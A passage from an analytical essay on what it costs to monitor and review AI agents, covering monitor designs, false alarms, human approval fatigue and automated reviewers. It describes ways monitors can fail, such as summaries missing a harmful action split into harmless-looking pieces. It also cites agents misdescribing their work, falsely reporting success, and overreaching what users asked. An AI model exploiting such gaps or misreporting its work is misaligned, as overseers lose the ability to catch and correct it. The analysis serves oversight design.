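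But agents can't keep their full history forever, and programs like the one McFadyen and colleagues used eventually replace the older part with a summary. From then on, each round costs the agent roughly the same amount, and the transcript grows in proportion to the tokens the agent processes. So for very long runs, the original range of 3.5 to 5.9 is the better guide, even for a monitor that reads everything only once.

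### Rereading, caching and notes

If a monitor that has to stop harmful actions rereads the full history after every round, its cost grows with the square of the run's length, as the agent's does. The table compares this design with some cheaper ones at GPT-5.6 Luna's prices, again with 2,000 new tokens per round. The figures exclude the cost of the monitor's verdicts and generously assume that the model can process the whole history at the same price per token.

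| What the monitor reads | 100 rounds | 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| The full transcript once, at the end | $0.04 | $0.40 |
| The full history every round, no caching | $2.02 | $200 |
| The full history every round, with caching | $0.24 | $20 |
| New text and its own notes, every round | $0.32 | $3.20 |
| New text and its own notes, every ten rounds | $0.07 | $0.68 |

Caching makes rereading cheaper without removing anything from the monitor's input. But the discount applies only if each new prompt begins with exactly the same text as the last one, so the developer can't edit or shorten the earlier history without paying to process it again. The cache also expires if the agent spends too long on a single step. Even with a 90% discount, a run that is ten times as long costs about 85 times as much to monitor.

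Incremental reading avoids this growth because the monitor reads only the new text and its notes on the run so far. In the table, the notes are 2,000 tokens long and the monitor rewrites them every round. Output on Luna costs six times as much as input, so writing the notes accounts for three quarters of the $0.32. Incremental reading therefore costs more than cached rereading until a run reaches about 140 rounds. Notes of 500 tokens would cut the cost for 100 rounds to about $0.11, but they would leave out more. Updating the notes every ten rounds is cheaper still, but the monitor may then detect a harmful action up to nine rounds late.

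A monitor that relies on notes can miss a threat because the notes are written before it is clear which details will matter. An agent might copy a password into a file in round 12, for a legitimate reason, and send that file to an outside address in round 400. If the monitor's notes don't mention the password, the transfer would look like an ordinary upload.

A monitor can also keep only a fixed number of recent steps. Some agents that operate a computer through its screen already limit their history like this, because screenshots use many tokens. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling in Local Computer-Use Agents* (2026) tested agents that kept zero, one, four or eight earlier screenshots over runs of up to 100 steps. Over 100 steps, a monitor that kept eight would read 864 screenshots, instead of 5,050 if it kept them all. It would catch a mistake whose signs all appear within nine consecutive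 steps, but not a connection between the first step and the fiftieth.

### Summaries of summaries

For very long transcripts, a developer can use hierarchical summaries. A cheap model summarises each part, and a stronger model reads only the summaries. Suppose a run produces a transcript of 2 million tokens, and Claude Haiku 5.5 reads it in 25 parts of 80,000 tokens each, short enough to avoid the model's higher price for long prompts. Reading costs $0.20, and writing a 2,000-token summary of each part costs about 3 cents in total. Claude Fable 5.2 can read the summaries for $0.40. The total is about 63 cents, compared with $16 for having Fable 5.2 read the whole transcript.

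The stronger model can only judge what the cheap one includes in its summaries. If an agent splits a harmful action into pieces that each look harmless, as OpenAI's long-running model did with an access credential, separate summaries may mention none of them. An agent could also misdescribe its work in the transcript, and a weak summariser might repeat that description as fact. Letting the stronger model read the original text wherever a summary looks odd would help with vague summaries, but it would still miss errors in confidently worded ones.

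How much a summary loses probably depends on the kind of task. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could work on them separately. A developer can safely divide a transcript of such problems among many monitors. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each new problem makes sense only to someone who knows what the agent has already tried. In that transcript, the connections between parts matter most, and they are what a summary of one part is most likely to omit.

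### Do monitors stay accurate on long transcripts?

Results from agents suggest that a monitor can do well on short runs and badly on long ones. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) analysed 10,664 agent runs and found that success fell as the number of steps rose, wherever the task was at all difficult for the model. An agent that seems reliable over 8 steps can fail almost every time by 32, and its results on short runs do little to predict this.

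The study tested only agents, but a monitor that keeps notes over hundreds of rounds is also doing a long task. If a crucial fact has a 99% chance of being kept each time the notes are rewritten, it has a 90% chance of remaining after ten rewritings and a 37% chance after 100. By this calculation, updating the notes less often makes them more reliable as well as cheaper.

A monitor that reads the full history doesn't rely on notes that may omit facts, but it can still perform worse when given more text, as Anthropic found with its Claude Code classifier and Google with its probes. Neither result shows how quickly a language model's judgement declines as a transcript gets longer. Developers could measure this by planting the same harmful action in transcripts of 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million tokens and comparing how often the monitor catches it.

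Checking each action separately avoids some of these problems, but false alarms add up. At Claude Code's rate of 0.4% per checked action, the chance of at least one false alarm rises from about one in three over 100 actions to 98% over 1,000. To keep the chance at one in three over 1,000 actions, the developer would have to cut the rate to about 0.04%, which would normally mean missing more harmful actions or paying for a better monitor. A September 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* describes a monitor of this kind, which can block individual actions during evaluations, and sets out what must be true for it to be effective.

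### A fixed monitor or one that keeps up

The figures so far are for a monitor that needs only a fixed level of ability, such as one checking for commands that delete files outside a project. That job doesn't get much harder as the agent improves, so the developer can keep moving it to cheaper models. But there may be a limit to these savings. Epoch AI warns that small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to be more brittle, and that benchmarks may make them look better than they are. A model could match last year's monitor on a standard test and still miss more problems in unusual transcripts.

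Other monitors have to understand work that only the newest agents can do. In its February progress report, METR (2026) describes an experiment in which a model monitored an agent doing a software task and had to flag whether the agent was also pursuing a second task. Accuracy depended on how strong the monitor's model was compared with the agent's. If this holds in practice, a monitor that isn't upgraded will catch less as agents improve, even if its price falls enough to offset the longer transcripts.

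A developer could use the best available model as the monitor, but would lose most of the benefit of falling prices, because new frontier models tend to cost about as much per token as the ones they replace. Reading the worked example's 200,000-token transcript once costs $1.60 on Fable 5.2, or $3.20 per completed task, forty times as much as on Luna. If the price per token stays constant, that cost grows in proportion to transcript length.

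As a compromise, a developer could use a monitor that is always a year behind the agent. If year-old capability costs a thirteenth as much, such a monitor would cost about 25 cents per completed task today. But the developer gets that discount only once, because next year's monitor will cost about as much per token as this year's and will have longer transcripts to read. The table assumes that time horizons double every 4.7 months and that transcripts grow at the same rate as the agent's token use.

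| Monitoring cost per completed task | Now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ability, price falls 13-fold a year | $0.08 | $0.02 to $0.04 | about $0.01 to $0.02 |
| Fixed ability, price falls 40% a year | $0.08 | $0.17 to $0.28 | $0.34 to $0.99 |
| One year behind the frontier | $0.25 | $0.85 to $1.44 | $2.90 to $8.50 |
| At the frontier | $3.20 | $11 to $19 | $38 to $110 |

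The bottom row is high partly because the strongest model reads every run. If a cheap first check sent it only 2% of runs, and those were of average length, the strongest model would add about 6 cents per completed task today instead of $3.20. That cost would still grow 3.5- to 5.9-fold a year, but the developer would have more time before it became a burden. The saving depends on the first check continuing to flag the right runs as agents improve, so that check may also need upgrading.

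### Are agents getting more expensive per hour of work?

When monitoring costs a roughly fixed percentage of what the agent costs to run, as in OpenAI's 20% figure, its future cost depends on the agent's. The philosopher Toby Ord asked whether agents are becoming more expensive for each hour of human work they replace. He calculated this hourly cost by dividing the cost of a task at the limit of a model's time horizon by the length of that horizon. If a model costs $20 to run on a task that takes a person two hours, its hourly cost is $10, however long the model takes.

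Ord used a chart that METR published with its GPT-5 results, showing how each model's time horizon grew with spending. Human experts cost about $120 an hour regardless of task length. Each model's hourly cost had a minimum, which ranged from 40 cents for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for OpenAI's o3. Beyond that point, each extra dollar extended the horizon by less. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, which Ord took as moderate evidence that the costs were rising exponentially.

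Jean-Stanislas Denain replied for Epoch AI in February 2026. He agreed that harder tasks often need more steps, which must be paid for each time, but pointed out that Ord had considered only models that were the best available when they came out, and so did not account for how quickly the same work gets cheaper afterwards. Denain estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two.

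Denain's reply is convincing for anyone who can wait. But a developer who always monitors the newest agents needs to know whether each new generation costs more per hour at its own limit, and the reply doesn't settle that.

A later reanalysis of METR's data compared the cost of each model's successful runs, on tasks close to its 50% time horizon, with what a person would have charged. Current frontier models cost around 3% as much as people, with no upward trend from one model to the next. Longer tasks weren't more expensive than short ones relative to human prices either. Time horizons still doubled about every three months when the analysis ignored successes that cost more than 1/32 of the human price.

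The two calculations differ so much because Ord's hourly figure depends on the budget needed to reach a model's full time horizon, and successes on much longer tasks help determine that horizon. Under his method, GPT-5 needs a budget of more than $10 to reach a horizon of one to two hours, although its median successful run on tasks of that length cost $1.29. The reanalysis estimates that this kind of calculation overstates the typical hourly cost of success by a factor of 9 to 64. The OpenAI costs on METR's chart were also estimated from the prices of o1, an older and particularly expensive model, as Ord pointed out.

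The 3% figure has weaknesses too. Models may succeed mainly on tasks that are cheap for them. Including failed runs noticeably raised the costs of some reasoning models, and an overseer also has to check those runs. METR's data give only total token counts, so the analysis priced every token at the average of the input and output rates. For long runs that consist mostly of cached input, the true cost could be much lower. These problems affect the 3% figure more than the trend, and the trend is better supported. Work near a model's limit doesn't seem to be getting more expensive per hour, although getting the last bit of performance out of a model can be.

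The two estimates imply very different oversight costs. At 3% of a $120 wage, an agent costs $3.60 per hour of work, and monitoring at 20% of that costs 72 cents. At Ord's figure of $120 an hour for GPT-5 on two-hour tasks, monitoring at the same rate would cost $24 an hour. The lower estimate is more relevant to a company that can limit its spending and give up on expensive runs, while the higher one is closer to what an evaluator pays to find out the most a model can do.

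### Cost per task and cost per hour of work replaced

Monitoring can get more expensive per task while getting cheaper per hour of work. Suppose time horizons grow 5.9-fold in a year and token prices stay the same. If α is 0.7, monitoring a task costs 3.5 times as much, but each hour of human work the task replaces costs 41% less to monitor. If α is 1, the cost per hour stays the same. Within AISI's range, any fall in token prices therefore makes monitoring cheaper per hour, even in the parts of the first table where the cost per task rises almost tenfold. That would change only if α were above 1 or the monitor moved to a more expensive model.

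For a company deciding whether to replace human work with an agent, the hourly figure is usually more useful. If the task in the worked example would take a person two hours at $120 an hour, the work is worth $240, and the total safety cost of 30 cents is about 0.1% of that. Having Fable 5.2 read every transcript would raise the safety cost to about $3.42, or 1.4%. But buyers also compare agents with each other, so a developer that spends $3.42 per task on safety may lose customers to one that spends 30 cents, even if both agents are far cheaper than a person.

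The cost per task, S, can also rise because people group the same work into fewer, longer tasks. If each task in the example were eight times as long, the cost of testing before release would rise from 20 cents to $1.60 per task, although the cost per hour of work wouldn't change. Under AISI's power law, each task would need 4.3 to 8 times as many tokens, so monitoring it should cost no more than monitoring eight short ones, and perhaps about half as much.

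An agent on a long task can also do more damage before anyone reviews the result. A user can review the work after each of eight one-hour tasks, but an agent on an eight-hour task may build seven more hours of work on a mistake from the first hour. A developer could spend some of the saving per hour on reviews partway through the run.

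## Which safety costs do not fall with token prices?

When a person reviews a run partway through, cheaper tokens don't lower the cost of their time. Developers and evaluators also pay people to attack their systems, to set the human baselines that models are compared with, and to build the tests. Some tests also need many hours on graphics processors.

### How labour limits the total saving

In the worked example, people review one attempt in a thousand. The table shows the cost if they review one in a hundred instead, still at $10 per review.

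| Cost per completed task | Now | After a tenfold fall in token prices |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before release, tokens | $0.10 | $0.01 |
| Tests before release, people | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| Monitoring | $0.08 | $0.008 |
| Human review | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| Total (S) | $0.48 | about $0.32 |

The total falls by a factor of only 1.5, compared with 2.2 in the original example. The general rule is Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who used it to explain why adding processors speeds up a program only so far. If a share f of the cost stays the same and the rest becomes k times cheaper, the total falls by this factor:

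1 ÷ (f + (1 − f)/k)

Labour makes up $0.30 of the $0.48, so f is 0.625 and a tenfold cut in token prices reduces the total cost by a factor of 1.5. Even free tokens would reduce it by a factor of only 1/f, or 1.6. A second tenfold cut would save less than two cents per task.

### What an expert's review costs

The $10 price of a review is an assumption, and a thorough review can cost much more. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) tested models on work from 44 occupations, such as preparing spreadsheets and presentations. Experts took an average of 109 minutes to assess a model's work, which costs $86 at the median wage for their occupations. Doing the task themselves would have taken 404 minutes and cost $361.

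The researchers then calculated the cost of having an expert try the model once, review the result, and redo the work if it wasn't good enough:

expected cost = model + review + (1 − w) × work by hand

GPT-5 itself cost about 76 cents per task, but experts preferred its work to a human's on only 39% of tasks, so the expected cost including review and rework was about $307. GPT-5 was 474 times cheaper than an expert before review and rework, but only 1.18 times cheaper after them. Free tokens would have saved another 76 cents. Trying GPT-4o first cost more than not using a model at all, because its work so often had to be redone.

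Newer models presumably need less rework, but their work still has to be reviewed. Even a model whose work was always good enough would make these tasks only about four times cheaper if expert review still cost $86 per task.

These experts judged the quality of whole documents, and someone checking one suspicious command could be much faster. At the same wage, $10 pays for about 13 minutes of review. If each review in the worked example cost $86 instead, reviewing one attempt in a thousand would add 17 cents per completed task, and reviewing one in a hundred would add $1.72. Reviews might also cost more as agents take on longer tasks. In GDPval, review took about a quarter as long as the work itself, and if that ratio held, doubling the length of a task would double the cost of reviewing it.

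### Red-teamers and human baselines

Expert red-teamers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the last of the four classifier systems that Cunningham and colleagues compared. METR assumed a rate of $150 an hour when it priced expert work on a machine-learning project, according to The Decoder. At that rate, 1,700 hours would cost $255,000, or about 2.6 cents per completed task in the worked example. Anthropic instead offered bounties, with maximum rewards of $25,000 to $35,000.

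Better safeguards can make each successful attack more expensive to find. Attacks that worked on all eight test questions took an average of 27 hours to find against Anthropic's original pair of classifiers. Red-teamers found only one such attack against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours. In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled its reward for an attack that defeats its whole biosafety challenge, from $25,000 to $50,000. Automated searches could eventually reverse this trend, since Anthropic's system has already matched its bounty hunters on one type of safeguard.

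The cost of human baselines rises with task length. RE-Bench's 71 expert attempts, at up to eight hours each, total at most 568 hours, which would cost about $28,000 at $50 an hour or $85,000 at $150. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000.

Many attempts also fail. Kwa and colleagues used 286 successful baselines from about 460 attempts, even though they paid bonuses for success and recorded people's screens to prevent cheating. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that in the larger collection their tasks came from, 61% of attempts succeeded and only 110 of 189 tasks had at least one success. At a 61% success rate, a successful 160-hour baseline would cost about $13,000, and three for each of 20 tasks would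 cost nearly $800,000. The total would probably be higher, because people would probably succeed less often on tasks that long.

If evaluators timed people on tasks at the limit of each new model's ability, the cost per baseline would grow as fast as time horizons, 3- to 10-fold a year on the estimates above. A 160-hour task takes one person four working weeks, and Lee doubts that METR could find enough experienced programmers, because many would have to leave their jobs. Evaluators can instead ask experts to estimate the time, which is much cheaper but less reliable.

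### Building tests and running them

An agent test needs a working environment, such as a copy of a website, and a way to tell whether the agent succeeded. Environments built for training models have the same parts, and Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people about them. A task for one of these environments typically costs between $200 and $2,000. A copy of a simple website costs around $20,000, and one interviewee put a good copy of a complex product like Slack at about $300,000.

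At those rates, 71 tasks would cost between $14,000 and $142,000 to build. Running AISI's 71 hacking tasks five times each would cost up to $14,000 on Claude Fable 5.2, so building a test can cost more than using it. An evaluator can spread the building cost over many models, but only while the tasks stay secret and hard enough. Secrecy also raises the price. Two founders of companies that build environments said that an environment sold to a single customer costs about four to five times as much as one sold to several.

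Models can now generate some tasks cheaply. *AgentSynth* (2025) produced tasks for computer-using agents at about $0.60 per trajectory. It compares this with TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of office work whose 175 tasks took people 3,000 hours to build, or about 17 hours each. But someone still has to check that a generated task can be solved and that an agent can't cheat on it. Barber and Denain's interviewees found it easier to hire experts than to manage them and control the quality of their work, and one lab researcher complained of many useless environments built on buggy, AI-written websites.

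Processor time makes up much of the cost of tests in which agents train models. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that one pass through RE-Bench's seven environments takes 56 to 336 hours on Nvidia's H100 processors. At the paper's price of $2.50 an hour, a pass costs $140 to $840, much less than the human baseline. A tenfold fall in token prices would reduce MLE-bench's $5,500 bill only to about $3,000, and rising processor rents would offset some of that saving.

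Cheaper tokens don't make evaluations finish sooner either. METR estimates that the runs in its one-to-two-week evaluations could in theory finish in about a day. Much of the remaining time is spent on work such as restarting broken runs and repairing faulty tasks.

### A thousand false alarms for each real case

Suppose one task in a million causes harm, and a monitor wrongly flags one harmless task in a thousand. In a million tasks, reviewers would receive about 1,000 false alarms and at most one real case. At $10 per review, finding each harmful case would cost about $10,000. Reviewing every flag would pay for itself only if finding a case prevented more than $10,000 of damage on average.

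At the same rates, the 20 million attempts in the worked example would produce about 20,000 false alarms and 20 harmful cases. The false alarms alone would use up the example's review budget, which covers one attempt in a thousand.

A monitor that looks accurate in a test can be far less useful when harm is rare. In *StepShield* (2026), a model acting as a judge caught 95.4% of harmful runs and wrongly flagged 5.6% of harmless ones. Because 8.1% of the test runs were harmful, 60% of the judge's alarms were correct. The table shows how this share falls as harm becomes rarer, assuming the same error rates.

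| Share of runs that are harmful | False alarms per real alarm | Review cost per real alarm, at $10 each |
|---|---|---|
| 8.1% | 0.7 | $17 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59 | $600 |
| 1 in 1 million | 59,000 | $590,000 |

*StepShield* calls 8.1% a realistic rate, but it seems far too high for a service whose customers mostly ask for ordinary work.

A better detector can save more labour than cheaper tokens would. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents that wrongly reported finishing a task. When each method flagged 10% of runs for human review, a small trained detector found 72% of these false reports, while the best language-model judge found 13%. Half of the detector's flags were correct, so reviewers would check two runs for each false report they found, compared with about 11 using the judge. The detector also ran over 3,000 times as fast and needed no graphics processor.

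OpenAI's experience suggests a developer can keep the number of escalated cases low. IT Brief UK reports that in five months of monitoring tens of millions of internal coding runs, about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts and went to human teams. Many of those came from OpenAI's own red-teaming, and no real conversation triggered the highest severity level. If the total was 20 million runs, people reviewed about one in 20,000, a far smaller share than in the worked example. But a serious investigation can take much longer than 13 minutes. If each one took eight hours at $150 an hour, reviewing one attempt in 20,000 would still add 12 cents per completed task in the example.

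The monitor also caught every interaction that employees had reported separately, which is reassuring but gives little evidence about whether it catches problems people don't notice.

False alarms affect users as well as reviewers. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which describes a detector for unauthorised agents on company computers, notes that a false alarm takes a few minutes of a security analyst's time. If the system sends the warning straight to the user, it interrupts someone who did nothing wrong, and users quickly stop trusting the system. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) also warns that people respond less to alerts after repeated false ones. It proposes using the runs a monitor has accepted as safe to find probable false alarms among the runs it has flagged.

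### Approving requests out of habit

Asking the user for permission is a form of review that takes up the user's time, which S does not include. It looks cheap because the developer doesn't pay for that time. If an agent asks 100 times during a run and each answer takes ten seconds, the user spends about 17 minutes answering. At $50 an hour, that costs $14 per attempt, or $28 per completed task if half of attempts succeed.

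Some users avoid the work of reviewing an agent's actions. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off, and nearly half of active command-line users have written rules that approve some commands automatically. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them, including 80 in which the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command without explaining its effect on the user's files.

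Based on research with software practitioners, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that users may repeatedly approve an agent's requests out of habit, fatigue or pressure to finish. A high approval rate therefore doesn't show that they trust the agent. One practitioner refused several requests, but the agent tried another approach, and the practitioner could no longer tell whether it respected the limit.

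Such approvals add little protection. In Anthropic's experiment, the paid testers blocked only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated check had allowed. Requiring both a tester and the automated check to approve each command would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

People supervise agents better when they have fewer or more meaningful decisions to make. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of requests for single actions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a study in which 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated agent that took 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who approved each action let through about 40% of the overreach, while a model that reviewed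 the actions let through about 46%. Anthropic's testers did far worse than its automated check, but they were looking for one bad command in a long coding session.

Yan also tested whether people could save time by setting rules in advance. The rules cut requests from 18 to about 11, but the time saved was uncertain once setup was included. 60% of the overreach still got through. Participants mostly chose "ask me" as the rule, then approved the action when asked.

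Limiting what the agent can access also reduces requests. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that Anthropic found 84% fewer requests when Claude Code ran in a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer. In the example of 100 requests, that would reduce the user's cost from $28 to about $4.40 per completed task. The protection depends on someone setting up the sandbox correctly.

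*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) simulates a reviewer who tires, so that sending more cases to a person can make the review worse. Anthropic's human testers also became less likely to refuse a dangerous command as their sessions went on. A developer can measure this decline by occasionally giving reviewers a bad request and blocking it before it takes effect. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends such tests, along with records of how quickly reviewers approve requests and how often they reject them. It argues that if approval is only a formality, the agent is more autonomous than described in the company's policy.

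### Can models take over the review?

There is good evidence that models can do much of this work. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) had several models investigate alerts and decide whether the activity behind them was malicious. The models could ask for more information before deciding. None missed more than 4% of the malicious runs, and together they misjudged 2 of 400 harmless ones.

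Those error rates would greatly reduce review costs in the worked example with a 1% review share, where people check 200,000 flagged attempts for $2 million. Having Fable 5.2 read each flagged transcript instead would cost $320,000. If it wrongly upheld 0.5% of the false alarms, people would have about 1,000 left to check, for $10,000. Human and automated review together would cost about 3 cents per completed task instead of 20, and S would fall from $0.48 to $0.31. A tenfold fall in token prices would then reduce S to $0.12, because most of the review cost would be for tokens.

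The saving could be smaller, since Fable 5.2 may wrongly flag some of the same transcripts as the first monitor. If it repeated a fifth of the first monitor's mistakes, people would have to check 40,000 cases, which would add 4 cents to the cost of each completed task.

Missed harm is a more serious problem. When the models in the security study saw only the alert and a brief overview, every model classified every malicious run as harmless, so a vote among them would also have been wrong. One model called everything harmless, which gave it a perfect score on the harmless cases. More information fixed the problem, so a developer should probably give a second reviewer different evidence before paying for a third.

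Judgements of quality are harder to check because experts disagree. GDPval's automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues still don't consider the grader a full substitute for experts. A grader that agrees with experts on ordinary work may also miss a rare kind of harm.

### What it costs to check the automated reviewer

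People can check an automated reviewer by rereading a random sample of the flags it dismissed. In the example, rereading 3,000 flags would cost $30,000, or 0.3 cents per completed task. But even if the reviewer had wrongly dismissed all 20 harmful cases, the sample would have a 74% chance of containing none of them.

Planting known harmful cases is a much stronger test. If the reviewer catches all 300 planted cases, the rule of three puts its miss rate for similar cases below 1%. If each case cost as much to build as an ordinary agent task, the set would cost $60,000 to $600,000, or 0.6 to 6 cents per completed task. People would also have to keep adding cases for new kinds of harm, because the test covers only the kinds someone has thought of.

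Even at the top of that range, automated review and its checking would cost about half as much as having people review every flag. Human review also costs more as customers complete more tasks, while the number of planted cases needed to check automated review depends on how small a miss rate the developer wants to demonstrate. At 100 million completed tasks, the same 300 cases would cost at most 0.6 cents per task. A developer with few customers would pay just as much for the set, so it might reasonably keep using people to review flags.
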